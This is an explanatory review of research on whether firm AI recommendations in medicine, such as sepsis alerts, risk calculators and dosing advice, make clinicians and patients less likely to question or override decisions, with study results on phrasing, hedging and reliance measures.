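# Do strong algorithmic recommendations discourage clinicians and patients from challenging medical decisions?

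## What counts as a strong recommendation, and what counts as a challenge

Algorithms now score patients for the risk of sepsis, mark suspicious areas on scans, propose diagnoses and drugs, and help insurers decide what to pay for. They also make mistakes, and the usual protection is a person who notices and objects. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) lists rules from the European Union's AI Act, the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association that call for a human who can override the output.

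Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in his hospital's emergency department when the computer system flagged a new patient for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She was elderly and her blood pressure was dangerously low. Euronews (2025) reported that, under the hospital's protocol, Hart was supposed to give her a large dose of intravenous fluid at once. But he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* gives Hart's account; the hospital would not comment.

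Do strong algorithmic recommendations, for or against a plan, make clinicians and patients less likely to object, as Hart did? Does it matter how the system presents its advice?

### Supporting and opposing a plan

Advice can favour or oppose a treatment, and it can separately agree or disagree with what the clinician already means to do. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician, Dr. Parker, wants to give no drug and monitor the patient closely. This advice favours treatment but opposes Dr. Parker's plan. The same advice would support a colleague who had already decided on blood thinners. Because agreement with the plan is what matters for challenge, a recommendation is called supportive from here on if it agrees with the decision a clinician or patient is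 inclined to take, and opposing if it contradicts that decision.

Advice that contradicts a person's view may silence an objection they already have, while advice that supports it may keep them from forming one. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may check an output less thoroughly when it reinforces what they already suspect. Similarly, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that people can scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. Pozzi and colleagues adopt the term "false confirmation" for cases where clinician and system agree and both are wrong. They criticise rules that require a second opinion only when the two disagree, since nobody knows beforehand which is right.

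### Where strength comes from

The strength of a recommendation is how firmly it favors one option. It can come from the wording, a number, the system's stated confidence, or the reasons shown with the advice.

Wording ranges from a descriptive flag, which reports a risk and leaves the action to the reader, to a prescriptive recommendation, which names the action. In Henderson, the screen showed a flag, and the protocol and the charge nurse turned it into an instruction, so people can make a recommendation stronger than the software made it. The flag may have been right, since the published account leaves open whether the woman had sepsis. Hart's objection was to the fluid.

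Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* that numerical precision and fluent language can make an output seem authoritative when it still needs interpreting. They point out that a score of 0.82 is a probability of 82% only if it has a defined outcome, a time horizon, a reference population and evidence that predicted risks match observed frequencies.

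Stated confidence differs from the size of the risk, though a screen may show both as percentages. A system can report high confidence that a risk is low. Stated confidence is also less useful for resolving disagreements than it seems. Pozzi and colleagues discuss a case from the philosophical literature in which a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently and with similar confidence. Without knowing how the algorithm reached its answer, the dermatologist has little basis for deciding how much to revise their own judgment.

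Explaining a recommendation may not help people catch its errors. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports earlier findings that users given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without examining their accuracy or logic. The effect is not reliable, however. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants failed to correct most of the wrong advice with or without explanations. They correctly overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

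### What a challenge looks like

A challenge is any act that puts a decision in question. The clearest example for a clinician is an override, which means acting against the algorithm's recommendation. Clinicians can also challenge a recommendation without overriding it, by asking for the reasons behind it, checking its input data, repeating a test, calling a colleague, or waiting until they know more. They can also accept part of the advice. Dr. Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, a compromise between her own plan and the software's, which Pozzi and colleagues do not count as overruling the system. Some of these options take time. A clot in the lung needs prompt treatment, so waiting for a second opinion could do harm.

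Patients seldom see an algorithm's output, let alone control it. But they can ask what part it played, ask for reasons, say which outcomes matter to them, seek a second opinion, decline the treatment, or appeal when an insurer refuses to pay. Di Palma and colleagues add that people should be able to contest the objective behind a recommendation as well as the recommendation itself. Given the same clinical facts, a system prompted from an insurer's perspective may favour different outcomes from one prompted from a patient's.

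Objecting to a recommendation carries risks for clinicians. Hart's colleagues took his refusal as defiance, at least in the moment. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports an August 2026 Black Book Research survey of 202 nurses, in which only 38% felt safe overriding AI and 56% said that managers treat its output as objective despite missing context. The sample is small, and the answers describe feelings rather than conduct. Still, a nurse who expects to explain every exception to a manager, or who fears the legal risk of disagreeing, may stay silent even when unconvinced by the AI's recommendation.

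### Automation bias, anchoring and reasonable deference

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the classic definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

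Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews two experiments. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. In the other, ten British breast-screening readers worked with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. As Sánchez notes, both experiments contained far more AI errors than a screening programme would meet, so they show that readers are susceptible to these errors but not how often readers are misled in ordinary practice.

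According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, highly accurate automation raises the rate of automation bias, which leaves clinicians less able to catch the failures that remain. What the software advises may matter too, because a normal result gives the clinician a reason to stop looking. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias as reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

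Anchoring is the pull that a first-seen answer or number has on a later judgement. It doesn't require a machine or trust in one. A clinician may check an estimate carefully and still end up too close to it because it was the first figure she saw. (For numerical answers, researchers often report the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two.) The anchor can also be the clinician's own first impression. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a large language model (an AI system that produces text). Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested, among other explanations, that physicians had anchored on their initial diagnoses and dismissed correct suggestions, but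 they tested none of these explanations. If that explanation is right, anchoring can make clinicians resist recommendations too much as well as too little.

Following a machine can also be sensible. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, consider a system whose errors are random, with no pattern a person could detect. To perform best, people should then always follow the system if it is more accurate than they are on average, and never if it is less accurate. Judging case by case improves performance only when people can recognise some of the errors. Pozzi and colleagues would limit deference further, because a clinician sees and hears things that the system does not process and has to answer to the patient for the decision.

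A physician has good reasons to defer to a system if she knows its record on similar patients and has looked for anything it may have missed. Another physician may sign the same order without checking. The order looks the same in both cases, so a single accepted recommendation, even a wrong one, is weak evidence of automation bias.

### Measuring whether people rely on the right advice

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a way to tell useful reliance from harmful reliance across many cases. Participants answer a question, see the AI's advice, and answer again. Without the initial answer, a researcher cannot know whether someone followed correct advice or would have said the same thing anyway. Two proportions then summarise what people do when they and the AI differ. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers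 cases where the person was right and the AI wrong:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the AI's correct answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept their own correct answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the AI wrong}}$$

Suppose a clinician disagrees with the AI in 50 cases and exactly one of them is right each time.

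| Clinician's first answer | AI's advice | Clinician's final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right (adopts the advice) | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (rejects the advice) | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (keeps her answer) | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (gives up her answer) | 5 |

Her RAIR is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and her RSR is 5 out of 10, or 50%. She ends with 35 correct answers, but she would have had 40 if she had followed the AI every time. She overrode it 15 times and was right to do so only five times.

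Researchers report both proportions because they can move in opposite directions. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* describes an online experiment in which 126 people classified images. Explanations shown with confidence scores made participants better at keeping their own correct answers but worse at adopting correct advice. If the study had reported only the first result, the explanations would have seemed to help people challenge advice.

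RAIR and RSR also leave out supportive advice, where the person's first answer matches the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. A study that reports only RAIR and RSR can show how people respond to advice that opposes their first answer, but it cannot detect false confirmation.

### Why more challenge is not always better

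If an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, a clinician answers them correctly 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, then the AI is right and the clinician wrong in 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% of cases. The clinician is right and the AI wrong in 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5% of cases. They therefore disagree in 30% of cases, and the AI is right in 22.5 / 30 = 75% of those disagreements.

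A clinician who overrode the AI at every disagreement would have an accuracy of 75%, the same as her own. One who always deferred to the AI would reach 90%. Perfect judgement about when to override would raise accuracy to 97.5%, because the clinician and the AI are both wrong in only 2.5% of cases. The clinician from the table, with her RAIR of 75% and RSR of 50%, would reach about 88% if she left the agreements alone, slightly worse than if she always deferred. When both kinds of error cost the same, overriding improves on deference only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Safety therefore depends on clinicians challenging the advice selectively, mainly in the cases where it is wrong.

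It is generous to assume that the clinician and the AI make errors independently, because a case that is hard for the clinician is often hard for the AI. If their accuracies stay the same but both are wrong in 8% of cases instead of 2.5%, they disagree in only 19% of cases, and the AI is now right in about 89% of those. But their shared errors have more than tripled, and no disagreement will draw attention to them.

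When a system performs poorly, a challenge to it is more likely to be right than wrong. Sánchez cites an outside evaluation of a sepsis model from the software company Epic, across 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms, so a nurse who doubted an alert would usually have been right. Epic says a later version performs better, according to Scientific American. Average accuracy is also of little help to a clinician whose patient has an obvious feature that changes the treatment, such as a dialysis catheter.

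### Final answers and objections

Most studies record people's final answers but not whether anyone objected. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments selected because they measured reliance through behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched after seeing its advice. Ten reported relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine reported relative self-reliance (RSR). These measures can capture an override, since a participant who keeps an answer against the advice has in effect overridden it, but they don't record whether anyone asked a question, requested reasons or called a colleague. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or online crowd workers, so they also provide little evidence about professionals treating patients.

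Research closer to the clinic has a similar gap. Only a minority of the 21 sources analysed by Di Palma and colleagues directly measured the quality of shared decision-making between patient and clinician; many measured accuracy, usability or workload instead. Di Palma and colleagues propose that future evaluations also assess whether people had an opportunity to disagree. In the Henderson case, a dataset of final treatments would include the dopamine that a physician ordered but not the nurse's refusal.

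Hospitals could count overrides in their own records, which Sánchez proposes as a subject for research. The count would be hard to interpret. A rate near zero may mean that clinicians accept every recommendation, that the model is accurate, or that the workflow leaves them no way to disagree. A high rate may mean that staff are vigilant, or that they are so tired of alerts that they dismiss them unread.

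## An instruction compared with a flag: the mental health emergency experiment

Researchers have seldom tested whether the phrasing of medical AI advice changes what clinicians do with it. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI and found only two that examined communication style. One of them, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), remains the clearest comparison of a prescriptive recommendation with a descriptive flag. The result is an older one, from participants who took part in 2021 and received advice from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

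### Eight calls to a crisis line

Adam and colleagues recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university mailing lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men in mental health emergencies, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police in each case. The researchers told them to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. Medics may get hurt if a patient is violent, and police may put a nonviolent patient at risk.

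The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it identified him as Muslim or did not mention religion.

A baseline group of 102 clinicians and 108 non-experts worked without AI. The other four groups received advice from a biased or an unbiased version of GPT-2, phrased as an instruction or as a flag. Training GPT-2 further on 2,000 short sentences was enough to make it recommend calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men.

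One instruction read "our model thinks you should call for police help". The corresponding flag read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model favoured medical help, the instruction groups saw a recommendation to send it and the flag groups saw no flag. Participants did not know which version they had, or even that the advice could be biased, according to *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* (Nadis, 2022), an MIT account of the study.

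### How often people followed the advice

The main measure was an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of calling the police rose when the model's advice favoured calling them. The odds are the probability of calling divided by the probability of not calling. A ratio of 1 means the advice made no difference. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Instruction, unbiased model | Instruction, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
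|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |
| Non-experts | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

To illustrate these odds ratios with an invented baseline, suppose a clinician has a 30% chance of calling the police when the model favours medical help. Her odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. An instruction from the biased model multiplies these odds by 2.82, to 1.21, which is a probability of about 55%. A flag from the biased model multiplies the original odds by 0.87, which gives a probability of about 27%. With the unbiased model, the probability would be 54% after an instruction and 40% after a flag.

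Because people followed the biased instructions, they also reproduced the bias. In the baseline group, neither clinicians nor non-experts were significantly more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. With biased instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men (interval 1.06 to 2.25), and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary left out (1.01 to 2.21). The ratios for non-experts were 1.55 and 1.72, so clinical experience gave no visible protection. With biased flags, the four ratios ranged from 0.79 to 1.12, and none differed reliably from 1.

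The baseline result may understate participants' prejudice. The summaries stated race and religion outright, and Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, an accent or a photograph might have brought out prejudices that plain text did not.

### Does the wording explain the difference?

Non-experts hardly responded to flags from either model, so flags protected them from bad advice but also kept them from benefiting from good advice. The unbiased model's influence on them fell from 2.87 with instructions to 1.18 with flags, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

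Clinicians seem more discerning, but the evidence that they distinguished between the two models is weak. They responded to the unbiased model's flags and not to the biased model's, and Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. But a rough comparison based on the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.05, meaning that a gap this large would occur about one time in 20 if clinicians treated both kinds of flag alike. The same calculation gives strong evidence that biased instructions influenced clinicians more than biased flags did.

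The evidence is also too weak to conclude that flags removed the racial disparity. For African-American men, the clinicians' ratio with biased flags was 1.12, but the interval ran from 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the 1.54 found with instructions. The lead author, Hammaad Adam, was more cautious in Nadis's account, saying that presenting the advice differently could limit the harm but not necessarily eliminate it.

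Instructions and flags also differ in content. An instruction combines an estimate of risk with a judgement about how much risk justifies calling the police, while a flag provides only the estimate. A clinician who sees a flag and sends medics may agree that the risk is raised but think medics can handle it, in which case she hasn't overridden anything. Leaving the choice of action to the clinician is an advantage if she is better placed to make it, but it means the experiment did not compare firm and gentle versions of the same message.

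The instruction and the flag differed less in content here than they would in most clinics, because participants already had a rule linking violence to the police. A descriptive display can imply an action even without such a rule. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of AI displays for sepsis care, notes that clinicians could infer a recommended plan from a risk score that was significantly better for one treatment than for the others. A display of what earlier clinicians had most often done could also work as a recommendation.

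The missing flag also complicates the comparison between instructions and flags. The odds ratios compare calls where the model favoured the police with calls where it favoured medical help. When the model favoured medical help, the instruction groups saw an explicit recommendation, while the flag groups saw only a blank. That recommendation may have reduced decisions to call the police, which would increase the ratio. Some of the difference between instructions and flags may therefore come from removing the advice to send medical help rather than from softening the advice to call the police. A nurse on a busy shift might also read a blank as reassurance, or fail to notice that the system had assessed the call. An explicit "low risk of violence" message would have made the comparison fairer.

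Like most studies of reliance, the experiment recorded only participants' final choices. Without their initial answers, there is no way to tell whether the advice supported or opposed what they already thought. Adam and colleagues accept that the decision was not strictly medical, but they compare it with deciding whether to restrain a violent patient or call hospital guards.

### A direct recommendation that physicians improved on

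Jackson and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2025, and their review includes no repeat of the hotline experiment. The review's other study of communication style found that "assertive" advice improved some of clinicians' attitudes toward the system. Favourable attitudes may make people less inclined to override a system, but measuring attitudes does not show how often people override it.

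A newer experiment with physicians suggests the opposite. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested 228 US critical care physicians in late 2025. Each physician decided how to treat four to six difficult sepsis cases, based on real patient records, by choosing among 14 to 16 plans that combined fluids with vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Five specialists had rated every plan beforehand without seeing the AI's output.

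Physicians saw a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid, depending on their group. Each physician also decided one case without AI. The researchers expected the less prescriptive formats to leave more room for independent reasoning.

| What physicians saw | Chose an optimal plan | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
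| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No AI | 47.1% | n/a |

The single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than the options to avoid. No format differed significantly from working without AI, so the result is not evidence that the system helped. But the physicians' decisions were much better than the direct advice they received.

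Physicians chose the AI's recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they worked without AI, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. But many adjusted the plan instead of accepting it whole, for example by keeping the suggested fluids and changing the vasopressor. The share choosing a plan one step away from the recommendation rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the recommendation was poor, and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. The rise alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes was significant. When the recommendation was poor, plans one step away were also optimal far more often than plans further away.

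The hotline participants, by contrast, had only two options, so they could only comply or do the opposite. The number of available responses may matter as much as the wording, because a physician who can object to part of a recommendation does not have to accept or reject all of it.

When the AI's list of treatments to avoid wrongly included good ones, physicians chose the listed treatments in 4.1% of decisions, down from 15.5% without AI. A warning can evidently discourage people from considering a sound treatment.

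Sivaraman and colleagues think that a simple recommendation prompted physicians to take a second look at the patient when it clashed with their own view. Their direct evidence is slight, because only seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder or re-evaluate the case. Five of them had seen the single recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical events, interprets its results similarly, suggesting that information alone may not have pushed participants to consider other decisions the way a conflicting recommendation does.

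The sepsis experiment does not overturn the hotline result. Its groups received different information, its cases were all difficult, and the researchers added the analysis of adjusted plans after collecting the data. The single recommendation named an action, as the police instruction did, but less insistently, calling it a plan "you may want to consider". A recommendation can be strong because it is specific or because it is insistent, and neither experiment varied one while holding the other fixed.

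### Changing only the tone

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) did hold the content fixed in *I'm Not Sure, But*, a study of lay people. They asked 404 US crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

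Participants agreed with the plain answers 80.9% of the time. When the answers were hedged in the first person, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People who had no AI answers scored 74.2%, so first-person hedging recovered most of the accuracy lost to a system that was wrong half the time. The same hedging would be less useful with a more accurate system.

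The hedges also affected reliance on correct answers. In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% on questions the AI got wrong, and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% on questions the AI got right. The impersonal hedge caused a larger drop on questions the AI got right, from 94.8% to 83.1%.

Unusually, Kim and colleagues also recorded whether participants checked the answers they were given. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. Searching is closer to a challenge than changing an answer is, because the person is questioning the advice before deciding.

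Outside medicine, the effect of tone can be very large. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" 0% of the time, compared with 68% for "I would answer it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's".

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found little sign of such an effect when 115 lay people judged 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Participants tended to rate the chatbot as confident whether its reply was meant to sound confident or tentative. But the test was weak because tone varied along with the medical content, every participant saw the replies in the same order, and nobody checked that the tentative replies came across as tentative. One reply meant to sound tentative dismissed a headache with visual disturbance as "probably just eye strain or dehydration", which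 many readers would take as firm reassurance.

The study did include a question about one form of challenge, seeking a second opinion. Agreement ranged from about 50% to 89% for replies with a disclaimer and from about 41% to 88% for those without. The replies differed in too many other ways to isolate the disclaimer's effect.

Language models may not express much caution unless prompted. *CLEAR* (2026) gave models medical questions with an explicit "I don't know" option, and GPT-5.2, since superseded, chose it in fewer than 1% of cases. Clinicians sometimes add caution themselves. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI-drafted clinical notes with the versions clinicians finalised, and found that their edits added hedging more often than they removed it.

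In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen patients at a Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot routinely cautioned against medications, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without such caveats. The care patients received shifted in the same direction, and patients with access complied less with their physicians. The study did not vary the chatbot's wording, so the drop in compliance could reflect what the chatbot advised, how firmly it did so, or simply the presence of another adviser.

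## When the algorithm's number contradicts the clinician's judgement

Suppose a general practitioner thinks a patient has a 10% risk of cancer, and a calculator then gives a figure of 30%. She might average the two figures, adopt the calculator's or keep her own. If the calculator had given 70%, she might have changed her estimate more, or she might have decided that the calculator was wrong about this patient. When advice is numerical, researchers can measure how far it is from a clinician's own estimate and test whether a larger gap persuades clinicians or makes them resist the advice.

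### Measuring the pull of a number

Most of this research reports the weight of advice, which can be written as a formula:

$$\text{Weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If the GP starts at 10%, sees advice of 30% and settles on 20%, the weight is (20 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she kept her own figure, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the calculator's.

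A clinician can move further towards the advice while giving it less weight. If the calculator says 70% and the GP settles on 25%, she has moved 15 points instead of 10, but the weight has dropped to 0.25. Psychologists have two accounts of what happens as the gap between the advice and a person's own estimate grows. According to social judgement theory, people reject messages that are too far from their own position, so beyond some point a larger gap produces a smaller move. The other account holds that people respond to the gap as they do to the loudness of a sound, moving further as it grows but by a little less for each extra point. Both accounts predict a falling weight, so researchers can tell them apart by checking whether the movement itself ever shrinks.

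The best weight depends on how accurate the advice is. If the clinician and the algorithm are equally accurate and their errors are independent, a weight of 0.5 gives the best estimates. If the algorithm is much more accurate, the best weight is close to 1. Like RAIR and RSR, the measure leaves out cases of perfect agreement, because the formula would divide by zero.

### General practitioners and a cancer risk calculator

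Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave 157 UK GPs 20 written cases of possible bowel cancer and asked them to estimate, for each case, how many of 100 such patients would have the disease. The GPs then saw the estimate from QCancer, a validated risk calculator, and answered again. Those who wanted to keep their first answer had to retype it, so that GPs who were only avoiding effort would not be counted as resisting the algorithm.

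On average, the GPs' first estimates differed from QCancer's by 16.5 percentage points, and the GPs then moved 10.2 points towards its figure. The mean weight of advice was 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.59), so as a group they weighted QCancer's estimate and their own about equally. But the weight was between 0.4 and 0.6 in only 12% of individual cases. GPs left their estimate unchanged in 29% of cases and adopted QCancer's figure in 27%.

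GPs changed their estimates more when the algorithm's estimate was further from their own, and this held across the whole range. In the model that Pálfi and colleagues fitted, each extra point of disagreement moved the GP's estimate by about 0.78 points when the two estimates were close together. The published coefficients imply that at a gap of 50 points, each extra point still moved it by about 0.58. The effect weakened slightly as the gap grew but never reversed, which fits the second account better than the first. It also conflicts with what experienced GPs said in an earlier study of 15 GPs who used QCancer with actors playing patients. They said they ignored the calculator when it contradicted them.

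About half of the 157 GPs had read a description of how QCancer was developed and how accurate it was. Reading it made little difference, as those GPs moved 0.37 points further than the others (interval −1.17 to 1.90).

The GPs were probably not too compliant in this experiment. QCancer was likely to be more accurate than they were, and Pálfi and colleagues think the best weight to give its estimate would have been close to 1. The cases also contained only facts that the calculator uses. A GP had nothing comparable to the dialysis catheter that Adam Hart noticed, so she had little basis for objecting beyond her own impression of the same facts. The experiment shows that doctors will revise a numerical judgement when good advice contradicts it, but it doesn't show how they respond to bad advice.

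The GPs had volunteered for a study they knew was about algorithms, so they may have been unusually willing to give weight to the algorithm's advice. But they also had to write down a first estimate, which GPs seldom do in a normal consultation, and doing so probably made them more reluctant to change it.

### The same estimate from an algorithm or a colleague

GPs might have changed their judgements just as much after any second opinion. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) tested whether the source matters by changing only the label on a second estimate. They recruited 283 palliative care clinicians, nearly all in the UK. Each read five summaries of patients with advanced cancer. For each patient, they estimated the probability of surviving the next two weeks, saw another estimate, and then answered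 again.

The second estimate always came from a prognostic algorithm called PiPS-B14. The researchers told 141 participants this, but told the other 142 that it came from another clinician. They described that clinician as a nurse to doctors and as a doctor to everyone else in this group.

Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.44 when it was labelled as an algorithm's and 0.31 when it was labelled as a clinician's. In the main analysis the difference was 0.12, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.18. This is a strong result because the advice was identical under both labels, and the researchers had told the algorithm group that the tool was as accurate as a doctor's or nurse's prediction. Nothing they said about accuracy justified the extra weight. Status doesn't explain it well either, since nurses gave less weight to advice labelled as a doctor's (0.32) than to the algorithm's (0.46).

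Bruun and colleagues also compared advice of different strengths, using cases in which the algorithm's estimate was 50%, 75% or 90%. The table gives the weight of advice, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Estimate shown | Labelled as an algorithm's | Labelled as a clinician's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.48 (0.42–0.54) | 0.31 (0.25–0.37) |
| 75% | 0.36 (0.32–0.41) | 0.27 (0.22–0.31) |
| 90% | 0.50 (0.45–0.55) | 0.37 (0.32–0.42) |

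The figures don't rise steadily down each column, as they would if a more decisive number carried more weight. But the comparison is weak, because estimates of different strengths came from different patients. Only one of the five summaries had an estimate of 50%, so anything unusual about that patient would look like an effect of the number. An estimate of 90% also contradicts a clinician who thinks 30% much more than one who already thinks 85%.

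Both experiments are now old, and both used conventional risk calculators. Bruun and colleagues recruited between October 2020 and April 2021, before chatbots made AI advice familiar. Clinicians who have since seen AI systems succeed and fail may give such advice either more weight or less.

### Doses in intensive care

Doctors often disagree about the right doses of fluid and vasopressor for a patient with sepsis. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 written cases each. In some cases the doctors had no advice. In others they saw the doses that other doctors had chosen, a dose suggested by an AI system, or the AI's dose with a simple explanation listing the patient data that had influenced it most.

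The AI's suggestion shifted fluid prescriptions by 90 ml an hour compared with prescriptions made without advice, and the shift was about the same (85 ml) when the explanation was added. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted prescriptions by 70 ml an hour, which was not statistically significant. The other doctors' doses were real ones and differed from the AI's, whereas in the trial on imminent death both sources gave the same advice. This comparison therefore does not show that algorithms influence doctors more than colleagues do.

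The direction of the advice also mattered. Doctors' prescriptions became more alike when the recommended dose was lower than they gave unaided, but spread out when it was higher. Nagendran and colleagues do not establish why, though some doctors may have accepted the larger dose while others held back. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, the study of sepsis displays, offers some support for this explanation. It describes clinicians adapting the AI's plan to their own style, often when the plan was more aggressive than their usual practice.

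Because none of this advice was deliberately wrong, the same research group built an experiment around dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing a nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and named doses of fluid and vasopressor. A screen then showed a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had written. Four of the six recommendations were safe. The two unsafe ones were for far too much or far too little of one or both drugs, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

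After seeing the recommendation, physicians chose their doses again and could ask for a senior colleague's opinion (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves). They also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The simulation is therefore one of the few experiments to record challenges as well as final answers.

| | After safe advice | After unsafe advice |
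|---|---|---|
| Would stop the recommendation | 29% (21–37) | 83% (75–91) |
| Wanted a senior or second opinion | 36% (28–44) | 57% (45–69) |
| Average shift in own fluid dose | 80 ml/h | 40 ml/h |
| Average shift in own vasopressor dose | 0.01 µg/kg/min | 0.08 µg/kg/min |

Physicians stopped most of the unsafe recommendations. Unsafe advice also led them to ask for a second opinion more often than before they saw any advice, when they had wanted one in 40% of cases. The paper's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92%, which includes cases where physicians let the recommendation stand but asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior colleague would have rejected it. Without that assumption, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

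The physicians' own doses are less reassuring, because the weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. This suggests that people can refuse to let a machine act on a number and still be influenced by it. Much of this influence seems to have been on physicians who knew they were unsure. In scenarios where unsafe advice clearly shifted the group's doses, the shift was no longer apparent among those who had not asked for help. Asking for help is a useful safeguard for a junior doctor with a consultant nearby, but on a night shift without one, the same doctor might give the altered dose.

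The 83% is probably higher than a hospital could expect. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them easier to stop. The physicians were under no time pressure and knew that the system had not been tested prospectively. In every case, they were also asked directly whether to stop it, a prompt that ordinary software seldom gives.

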